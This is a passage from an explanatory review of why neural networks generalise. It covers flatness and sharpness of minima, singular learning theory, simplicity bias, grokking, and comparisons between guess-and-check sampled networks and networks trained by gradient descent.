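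Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that curvature is a property of the weights, not of the function they compute. If a model's output depends only on the product of its two weights, the settings (2, 3) and (0.2, 30) give the same output on every input and so generalise equally well, yet the second is about 70 times as sharp as the first. The same rescaling works on a hidden layer of any ReLU network, so any minimum with some curvature can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Rescaling can therefore make a network that generalises well sharper than one that generalises badly.

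The size of the surrounding low-loss region is no better as a measure of flatness. In the two-weight network, the points where ab is close to 6 form a strip that narrows as a grows but has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that the low-loss region around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer likewise has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima are equally flat by this measure.

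One reply is to measure flatness by changing each weight in proportion to its size. If a grows by a small fraction s and b by a small fraction t, the loss rises by about 36(s + t)², whether the weights start at (2, 3) or at (0.2, 30). *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several papers that propose measures unaffected by rescaling. But rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function, and Dinh and colleagues point out that other changes of coordinates can also alter the curvature drastically. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that most theoretical guarantees based on stable minima cover only two-layer ReLU networks or diagonal networks, and that these guarantees still depend on how the weights are scaled.

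The objection rules out curvature as a complete explanation of generalisation. Flatness may still help predict generalisation among the weights that training reaches, since gradient descent rarely ends at weights like (0.2, 30), but this has to be tested by experiment.

### What experiments have found

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, is a training method designed to find flat minima. At each step it moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy, and in 2023 Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma examined whether flatness is the reason. They found that in some two-layer ReLU networks, the flattest solutions that fit the training data provably generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions only memorise the data, and SAM fails to find one that generalises. In a third group,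 some of the flattest solutions also memorise, but SAM still finds ones that generalise, so its success there must depend on something besides flatness.

Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures adjusted for rescaling in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). Across image classifiers and fine-tuned models, sharpness did not correlate well with test error. It was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on out-of-distribution data. (Among language models with equal training loss, however, Liu and colleagues do connect flatness with better performance on later tasks.)

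Networks can also generalise well without the noise of SGD. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using the full training set at every step, and reached over 95% test accuracy, about the same as SGD. To match it, they trained for longer, limited the size of the gradients and added a penalty on large gradients to the loss. That penalty may itself favour flat regions, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the need for noise than against the role of flatness.

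Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, varied the amount of training data. They moved each trained network's weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of each layer's weights, and recorded how far the weights could move before the training loss passed a threshold. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region around the network, then compared pairs of networks on the same training loss.

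| Networks compared | Larger low-loss region | Better test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with or without extra mislabelled examples | Without | Without |
| Trained with SAM or with AdamW alone | SAM | SAM |
| Trained with small or large batches | Small | Small |
| Image classifiers trained on few or many correct examples | Few | Many |
| Trained briefly or for much longer on modular arithmetic | Briefly | Much longer |

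A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a solution to the 60-image problem. It scores 97.7% on the test set, while a network trained on only 60 images scores 67.5%. But in the loss for those 60 images, the better network sits in a much smaller region, and training on them alone never reaches it. Adding images raises the loss around the solutions that were previously flattest, until the better solution is flat by comparison.

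The last row concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. The volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose and training loss hardly changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network uses a simple rule even though its weights need to be precise. Their volume estimates are rough, because the longest distance dominates the result in a space with so many dimensions. But for the image classifiers, the typical and shortest distances mostly gave the same ranking.

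These results are consistent with each other if flatness matters only when comparing networks trained on the same data, and even then not always. Preferring flat solutions helps training avoid the many sharp solutions that generalise badly, but it also excludes a few sharp ones that generalise better than any solution training finds.

### When curvature is too crude

Curvature also does not determine how wide a minimum is when the curvature is zero. The losses w², w⁴ and w⁶ all have their minimum at w = 0, with curvatures of 2, 0 and 0. The loss stays below ε = 0.0001 on an interval of length 0.02 for w², 0.2 for w⁴ and 0.43 for w⁶. Over-parameterised networks have many directions of zero curvature, and the Hessian cannot distinguish between them.

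Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the threshold falls. As ε approaches zero,

volume with loss within ε of the minimum ≈ c·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that adds only a logarithmic correction. For w², the length of the interval is 2·ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, λ is 1/4. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases. If the loss has positive curvature in all d weight directions, λ is d/2, but it is smaller when some directions leave the loss unchanged. The two-weight network has λ = 1/2 instead of 1, because the loss stays the same along the curve ab = 6.

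λ also avoids the rescaling objection. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a proof that smooth, reversible changes of coordinates do not affect λ near a given solution. For example, rescaling (2, 3) to (0.2, 30) changes the constant c but leaves λ at 1/2.

The theory makes exact predictions for Bayesian learning, which gives every region of weight space a probability according to how well the weights in it fit the data. With n examples, the most probable region is approximately the one with the lowest value of

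n × (loss at its best point) + λ·ln n.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that a Bayesian learner can therefore prefer a simpler solution to a more accurate one. Suppose one solution has a loss higher by 0.001 but a λ lower by 10. It is more probable than the other until n reaches about 117,000. If the losses are equal, only the difference in λ matters. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 makes the simpler solution about 50,000 times as probable, ignoring smaller terms.

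Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so it may not find the solutions that are most probable in this sense. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

For real networks, researchers have to estimate λ by sampling. They run a noisy version of training that stays close to the trained weights and measure how much higher the loss is on average. A small increase means a low λ. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues did this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was close to a straight line over much of training. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural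 Networks* (2026) summarises work by other researchers, who used separate estimates for parts of a transformer to follow how its attention heads specialise.

So the estimates do track something about a network's complexity, but their accuracy is harder to judge. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that without known values to compare against, it is hard to check whether the sampling has run long enough, and choosing its settings takes a lot of effort. Exact values exist for deep linear networks and some other simple models, but not for large transformers. The Pythia results compare models of different sizes and stages of training, so they do not test whether training favours a lower λ among solutions with equal loss.

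## Do networks prefer simple functions?

Most random settings of an ordinary network's weights compute simple functions, and trained networks tend to do so too. This helps when the correct function is also simple, but a network may rely on a simple feature when a more complicated one would predict better. Researchers also use "simple" in several senses that can conflict.

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function, so if we draw the weights at random, some functions come up more often than others. Consider a neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. There are 16 ways to label its four possible inputs. If we draw w1, w2 and b uniformly from −1 to 1, the neuron gives the same output for all four inputs in about 54% of draws. It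 computes "both inputs are 1" in about 2% of draws. It never computes "exactly one input is 1", because no values of w1, w2 and b produce that function.

### Counting functions in random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this count for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and a yes-or-no output. The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. The network can express almost all of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions.

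Researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and ranked the resulting functions by how often they appeared. The function of rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7·r), so the most common function should make up about 1% of the samples. If every function were equally likely, we would not expect to see any particular one even once. Across all possible functions, the formula implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample covers only the first eight or so.

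They then compressed each string with a Lempel-Ziv method, which saves space by referring back to patterns that have already occurred. A string of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a string of coin flips hardly compresses at all. All the common functions had short compressed lengths. This fits a bound from information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of the function f, K(f) is its compressed length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f.

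Such a bound holds because we can describe a function by its place in a list ordered by probability. At most 1/P functions can have a probability of P or more, so the place takes about log2(1/P) bits to write down. A function that comes up once in a million draws therefore has a description of about 20 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the network. This means that common functions must be simple, but it doesn't guarantee that every simple function is common. For example, the single neuron never computes "exactly one input is 1", which has a short description. The bound would also hold if all functions were equally likely, so only the experiment shows that networks have a preference.

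Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this preference is the main reason why networks generalise, since real problems mostly have structured answers. They also turned it into a guarantee. If random weights fit all m training labels with probability P, the expected error ε on new inputs satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

For a convolutional network that sorted 10,000 MNIST digits into two classes, this gave a maximum error of 13.4%, while the actual error was 2.3%. The 13.4% figure implies that random weights would fit those labels with a probability of roughly e^(−1,400), whereas coin flips would match them with a probability of only about e^(−6,900). The guarantee assumes but does not show that training picks among the fitting solutions roughly as random drawing would.

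### Weakening the preference

These results did not show that the preference for simple functions causes good generalisation, because the researchers could not change the preference much. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to change it with tanh neurons, which squash their output to between −1 and 1. If the random weights of a deep tanh network have a large enough spread, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The functions that these random weights produce are then more complex.

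They used the same 128 inputs and ten-layer networks, and varied the spread σ from 1 to 8. They trained each network until it fitted 64 of the inputs, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set. On simple targets, the chaotic network with σ = 8 made many more errors than the network with σ = 1, and it usually learned a function more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random from all the functions that fit did no better than chance on any target.

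The chaotic network was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was not enough for simple functions to dominate, because the number of functions with a description of K bits grows like 2^K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls only like 2^(−K/2), a particular 100-bit function is about 34 million times less likely than a particular 50-bit function. But there are 2^50 times as many 100-bit functions, so as a group they are about 34 million times more likely.

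In another test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every function above a chosen complexity. As they raised this limit past the complexity of the target, the learner with no preference among functions made steadily more errors, while the error rate of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed. Allowing complex functions did the network little harm because it rarely picks them.

Changing σ also changes where gradient descent starts, so the worse results could come from training. To check this, the researchers multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that functions at that level fit the training set. This calculation involves no gradient descent, yet it predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks.

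The pattern also appeared on images. With 1,000 training images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, networks with larger σ or more layers had higher test error. The gap shrank when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex. They present the preference for simple functions as an explanation of why large networks generalise, but leave open why one good network generalises better than another. They could not make the preference much stronger, so they could not test whether doing so would help or hurt.

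### The architecture sets the preferred complexity

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by frequency, polynomial order and compressed length. A function has high frequency if its output changes often as the input moves.

| Part of the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
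|---|---|
| ReLU and similar neurons | Low |
| Residual connections, layer normalisation | Lower |
| More neurons per layer | None |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian neurons | Much higher with large weights or many layers |
| Multiplying activations together, as attention does | Higher |

ReLU networks stayed simple at any depth and with weights of any size. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model, also produced fairly compressible text. The text became more complex when Teney and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with tanh or sine neurons, and less complex when they used ReLU.

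To test whether this matters after training, researchers gave networks several whole numbers from 0 to 15. The networks had to predict whether the remainder, when the sum of these numbers is divided by M, was in the lower half of its possible range. With a smaller M, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 it fitted the training data perfectly and failed on new inputs. Some networks with other types of neurons learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that multiplies each neuron's input. Others failed even after tuning, so the right level of complexity does not guarantee that a network will learn the rule.

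A preference for simple functions therefore depends on the architecture. Teney and colleagues suggest that engineers settled on ReLU neurons and residual connections partly because these suit the data people care about.

### Three meanings of "simple"

A function can be simple because it has a short description, has a low frequency, or is learned early in training. The last two are related because networks tend to learn the low-frequency part of a target function before the rest, a tendency called spectral bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) credits this finding to Nasim Rahaman and colleagues.

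A training step on one input also changes the network's output on nearby inputs. If the current error varies slowly across inputs, neighbouring examples push the output in the same direction and their effects add up. If the error changes sign from one example to the next, the pushes largely cancel and the network learns slowly. Teney and colleagues stress that this concerns the order of learning, whereas their own measurements are of untrained networks.

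The three meanings of simplicity often agree. On random networks, Teney and colleagues found that frequency and compressed length rose and fell together. But the remainder of a sum after division by 4 has a very short description and a high frequency, and the ReLU network failed to learn it. A smooth curve through ten random heights has a low frequency, but its description must list all ten heights. What a network learns early also depends on the data and the optimiser, which is why SGD could learn the shape of a digit before the shorter rule based on a faint pixel.

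So evidence for one kind of simplicity does not necessarily support the others. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) treats the definition of simplicity as unsettled and proposes fitting a polynomial to the trained network and penalising the polynomial's high-degree terms. This measure is closer to one based on low frequency than to one based on short description length.

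### When networks ignore the better feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. They built data with 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. On the simplest feature, positive examples lay between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separated them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

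The researchers tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values with values from other examples chosen at random. Accuracy fell to chance when they scrambled the simple feature but didn't change when they scrambled all 49 complex ones. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet networks trained without the simple feature learned the bands in the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

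An experiment with images gave the same result. One class showed a handwritten 0 above a car, and the other a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicles had no effect on their predictions. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Ignoring the vehicles doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the digit always predicts the label. In a further experiment by Shah and colleagues, ignoring the complex features did reduce accuracy. They made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that using it alone could give at most 95% accuracy. The 49 other features now had seven bands each and still predicted every label. Across six networks, training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, but test accuracy was only 94.0% to 94.9%. Scrambling the simple feature reduced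 test accuracy to about 50%. The networks had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature misclassified, even though any one of the other features was enough to classify them all correctly. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not fix this.

Relying on one feature also makes a network fragile. A classifier that used all d features would have a margin that grows like √d, but here a small change to the simple feature flipped the predictions. This need not conflict with the theorems in which gradient descent favours large margins, because those theorems describe the limit of unlimited training and, in deeper networks, guarantee only a stationary point. Shah and colleagues proved their result for a two-layer ReLU network after a limited number of steps, with a loss that reaches zero once the scores are high enough. By then, the weights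 on the simple feature are roughly √d times as large as those on a feature with three bands.

It is less clear how often this happens with natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such experiments use partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a "feature". A network can also learn a feature and still ignore it, as Vasudeva and colleagues showed with their refitted networks.

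Some researchers therefore try to work against the preference for simple functions. Shah and colleagues found that neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made networks use the complex features. Teney and colleagues had more success with digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the target. Networks that preferred low complexity relied on the colour, while those that preferred medium complexity learned the digit best. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes distrusting easy solutions to hard problems, and uses a small network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut.

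### Grokking: one run, two solutions

In grokking, a single training run moves from a solution that memorises to one that follows a rule. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers learning arithmetic. The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 = 2. With p hours there are p² possible pairs of numbers to add, and the training set includes only some of them.

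*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the effect in a two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the 9,409 sums for p = 97. After a million steps, the network got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the others was still close to chance. Around ten million steps, its test accuracy jumped to 100%. The delay depends on the amount of training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the sums because, in its set-up, networks with more data generalised without the usual delay.

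In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule that a transformer had learned. It turns each number a into the angle 360°·k·a/p for a few whole numbers k, called key frequencies. It then uses trigonometric identities to add the angles of the two inputs, and gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(360°·k·(a + b − c)/p).

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. With p = 113 and k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. Adding the scores for several values of k widens the gap, because the near misses are different for each k. (Networks can also solve the task with other algorithms.)

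The rule has a far shorter description than a table of thousands of memorised sums, but the network learns it later. Nanda and colleagues also found that the part of the network that computes the rule grows smoothly after training accuracy reaches 100%, so the change inside the network is more gradual than the jump in test accuracy.

### Why the rule replaces the memorised answers

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses weight decay to explain why a network switches from memorising answers to applying the rule. The paper calls the part of a network that carries out one method a circuit. Even when the network gets every training answer right, higher scores for those answers still lower the loss, but producing them requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. An efficient circuit produces high scores from small weights, so the total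 loss falls when weight moves from a less efficient circuit to a more efficient one. According to the paper, grokking happens if the circuit for the rule is more efficient than the one for memorisation but slower to learn.

Memorisation should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has to store every new example. Suppose memorising requires a squared norm of 0.01 per example, while the rule requires 15 in total. With 3,000 examples, memorising requires 30, so weight decay favours the rule. With 500 examples, it requires 5, so weight decay favours memorising. The two are equal at 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size in this illustration.

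Varma and colleagues tested this account on one-layer transformers with p = 113. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while networks that relied almost entirely on the rule did not.

They also predicted that a network could lose the rule after learning it. They trained networks on all the sums and then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay did not change that size, because it affects both circuits alike. In 200 further runs near the critical size, at least six ended with a mixture of both circuits. One of these reached a test accuracy of 83%.

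Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, so their results are strong evidence for the account when networks are trained with weight decay. But grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent then plays the same role. They do not explain why the rule takes longer to learn.

### Why the switch comes late

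Lyu and colleagues offer one answer to the question of timing by studying networks with large starting weights and slight weight decay. At first, such a network behaves like a fixed kernel, as described earlier. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the contribution of the starting weights from size α to α·e^(−λt), where λ is the decay strength and t is the training time. At about t = (ln α)/λ, this contribution is no longer large, and the network moves towards the solution with the smallest norm or, in classification, the largest margin.

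In the diagonal linear network from the running example, weight decay shrinks u₁ and v₁ by the same factor, and likewise u₂ and v₂. With tiny steps, the network therefore stays close to the solution that training without decay would reach from a start of α·e^(−λt). As t grows, a single run passes through the solutions that separate runs without decay reach from smaller and smaller starts. A run with α = 10 and λ = 0.001 goes as follows.

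| Training time | Equivalent start | w1 | w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after fitting the example | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2,300 | 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
| 4,600 | 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.42 |
| 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

The network fits its training example almost exactly throughout, but its prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to nearly 0. If α were a million, the network would stay near (1, 2) until about time 13,800 and then make the same change in the same amount of time. A larger α therefore delays the change without lengthening it, so the change looks sudden compared with the time before it.

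Whether the switch helps depends on the true rule. The network groks if that rule is y = 2.5·x2, but starts out right and then becomes wrong if it is y = x1 + 2·x2. Lyu and colleagues showed both outcomes in larger diagonal networks and called the harmful one "misgrokking". In their modular addition experiments, larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the switch, as the theory predicts. Without decay, the network still generalised in the end, but gradually. The proof requires smooth neurons, so it does not cover the ReLU network used for modular addition.

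Another explanation is that networks generalise when the norm of their weights is in a favourable range. *Omnigrok* (2022) found that the norm peaked while the network was overfitting and then fell. Starting with smaller weights and holding their norm constant almost removed the delay before generalisation. Lyu and colleagues object that the norm can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling a homogeneous network's weights changes their norm but not the network's classifications.

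Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) give a further reason for doubt in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*. They compare memorisation to a liquid that cools so fast it sets into glass, and grokking, the later shift to generalisation, to the slow settling of that glass. For transformers on arithmetic tasks, they estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no bottleneck of rare settings between memorising and generalising, which counts against theories that liken grokking to an abrupt phase change such as freezing. They also found that the kinds of solution that more weight settings produce generalised better. Training can evidently reach a memorising solution first, even when generalising solutions are more common.

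The experimental optimiser WanD removed the delay before generalisation without restricting the weight norm. It produced networks that generalised with large weights, so generalisation does not require small weights. This is compatible with Varma and colleagues' account, which concerns the circuit that weight decay favours when it is used. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) notes that training with WanD is unstable, so for now the optimiser is more useful as a counterexample than as a way to train networks.

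## Would randomly sampled networks that fit the data generalise as well as trained ones?

In most direct comparisons so far, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data do not generalise quite as well as trained ones, although they predict new cases far better than chance. Researchers can find such networks by drawing all the weights at random, testing the network on the training examples, and repeating until a draw fits them. This method, called guess and check, uses no gradients, so if the resulting networks generalise, the reason must lie in the architecture, the data and the distribution of the random weights.

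The volume hypothesis is the claim that, by volume, most of the weight settings that fit the training data generalise well. If it is true, good generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, and gradient descent is mainly a fast way to reach a fairly typical solution. If it is false, gradient descent reaches unusual solutions, and its implicit bias has to explain why they generalise. Neyshabur and colleagues took the second view, asserting that most of the solutions that fit the data in a large network would overfit horribly.

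Regions of weight space often have infinite volume, so researchers measure a region's size by the probability that randomly drawn weights fall in it. The hypothesis concerns all the solutions that fit the training data, taken together, not the volume around a single minimum.

In the running example, suppose we draw w1 and w2 from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and accept the first pair whose output on (1, 2) is within 0.01 of 5. This takes about 3,400 draws on average. The accepted pairs are spread along the line of solutions around (1, 2), and their predictions for the new input (1, 0) have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.89. Gradient descent that starts from weights drawn from the same bell curve gives almost the same spread of predictions, because it changes the weights only in the direction of the training input. In networks with hidden layers, unlike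 in this linear model, the two methods can give different results.

### Why a likely function takes few examples to learn

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess and check needs a number of examples roughly proportional to ln(1/p), where p is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the true function.

The whole sequence of random draws in guess and check can be fixed before seeing any data. The true function fits every training set, so the search ends no later than the first draw that produces it. If each draw has probability p of doing so, this takes 1/p draws on average, and guess and check therefore chooses from about 1/p candidates that do not depend on the data. A candidate that gets at least a fraction ε of new cases wrong fits n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most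 e^(−εn). The chance that any of the 1/p candidates is this bad and still fits is then at most about e^(−εn)/p, which becomes small once n is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

The full proof also allows for the random length of the search. For p below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, the error is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > (ln(1/p) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

If p is one in a billion, about 730 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence. Making p another billion times smaller raises the number needed by only about 410. Yakir Berchenko applied the same reasoning in 2024 to a "naive algorithm" equivalent to guess and check.

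We still need to know how small p is in a large network. Suppose a network with 5 hidden neurons computes the true function, and we draw networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. Both have 100 inputs, and each weight takes one of 256 values, including zero. The large network computes the true function if five of its hidden neurons have the same weights as the small network's and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 500 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones. The other 99,500 weights can take any value, because they feed only into neurons whose outgoing weights are zero.

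So p is at least 256^(−1,500), and ln(1/p) is at most about 8,300. If all 101,000 weights had to take particular values, ln(1/p) would be about 560,000. By this bound, about 83,000 examples are enough for an error below 10%. Each neuron we add to the large network requires only one more weight to take a particular value. Buzaglo and colleagues prove similar results for deeper and convolutional networks.

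The guarantee depends on there being a narrow network that computes the true function. With random labels there is generally no such network, so the bound becomes useless. The guarantee also doesn't establish whether networks trained by gradient descent generalise even better than randomly sampled ones that fit the same data.

### Comparing random networks with trained ones

An earlier paper by Mingard and colleagues, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), took many functions that fit the training set and compared the probability that SGD finds each one with the probability that a randomly drawn network computes it, given that the network fits the training set. The two probabilities were closely correlated, and SGD mostly found the few functions that random sampling strongly favours. The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, although it causes some smaller differences.

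This is good evidence that the architecture matters a lot, but it does not show whether the two methods generalise equally well. Probabilities that vary over many orders of magnitude can correlate closely and still differ enough to affect test error. The probabilities for random sampling also came from an approximation that assumes infinitely wide networks.

In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis and ran guess and check. They drew each weight of a small convolutional network uniformly from −1 to 1, kept the networks that fitted the data, and compared them with networks trained by SGD. They calculated each network's loss after dividing its output by a measure of the size of its weights, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its predictions. Among networks with similar normalised loss, the random and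 trained ones had similar test accuracy.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights from −1 to 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while that of guess and check hardly changed.

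The scale of the weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change how they classify images. It does affect SGD. Initial weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so once the network classifies all the images correctly, its loss and gradients are close to zero. Training then practically stops, with the decision boundary still close to some of the images. Training that starts from smaller weights continues long enough to reach a larger margin.

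Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The same architectures therefore had better solutions that random sampling usually missed, so the volume hypothesis is false for these networks and this amount of data.

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three kinds of network. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but about the same when found by guess and check. Width also did not change the chance that a random draw fitted the data, so its benefit came from training. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess and check, but Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend when they normalised the loss in a way that tracks the margin more closely. Deeper networks generalised worse with guess and check, and the same or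 worse with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute this decline to the architecture and do not claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

SGD does not find the best available solutions either. The narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images. Its weights also fit any small subset of those images, but SGD does not find weights that generalise as well when trained on the subset alone.

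The main weakness of these experiments is their small training sets. Coin flips match the labels of 32 images in two classes about once in 4.3 billion tries, and the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of images. Peleg and Hein could therefore use at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10.

### Width hurts and depth helps in matrix factorisation

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit by proving theorems about products of matrices. In the earlier table with rows (1, 2) and (?, 4), gradient descent on a product of two matrices, starting near zero, fills the missing entry with a number close to 2.

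The result of guess and check depends on the width, the number of hidden neurons between the two matrices. With one hidden neuron, the product always has rank one, so any draw that fits the known entries also puts 2 in the gap. Such a network is not over-parameterised, since it cannot produce every table. With very many hidden neurons, each entry is a sum of many small random terms, and the four entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve. The three known entries then give no information about the fourth, so guess and check fills the gap with a random number centred on zero.

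The general theorem covers products of any depth, with or without an activation function between the layers, as long as negating the activation function's input negates its output. This includes linear and tanh neurons but not ReLU neurons. As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better at predicting unmeasured entries than a single random draw that ignores the data. If the weights come from a normal distribution, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. By contrast, gradient descent provably recovers low-rank matrices in the two-layer linear case, given small starting weights and suitable measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent.

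The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues, because that guarantee requires more examples as the network gets wider, while the theorem keeps the number of measurements fixed as the width grows without limit. The theorem also keeps the required training loss fixed, so it doesn't rule out that requiring a lower loss would help at each width.

Depth has the opposite effect. Every random layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound with each layer. When many layers are multiplied together, the largest singular value is usually much larger than the rest, so nearly all random draws are close to rank one. If the true matrix also has rank one, a draw that fits suitable measurements is probably close to it. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance of failure falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. Their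 proof assumes linear layers and rescales each product to a fixed size.

This result depends on the architecture suiting the problem, since a strong preference for rank one would presumably not help if the true matrix had a high rank. It also differs from what Peleg and Hein found in image networks, where depth made guess and check worse. Random draws with more layers fitted the training labels less often, which suggests that depth made the functions more complex, whereas it makes products of random matrices simpler.

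Experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Gradient descent did well at every width and depth with linear and tanh neurons. It did somewhat worse with leaky ReLU neurons, which the theorems do not cover, but width and depth still affected guess and check in the same way.

### Estimating volumes by simulation

For larger problems, researchers can estimate the volumes without having to find a network that fits the data by random sampling. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as their energy, then uses simulation methods from physics to estimate how much volume belongs to each combination of training loss and test performance. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume entropy. At each level of training loss, the researchers compared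 the solutions with the most volume to networks that SGD had reached with a tuned learning rate and batch size.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Largest-volume solutions compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals of coloured points | 40 | 116 | Better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better |
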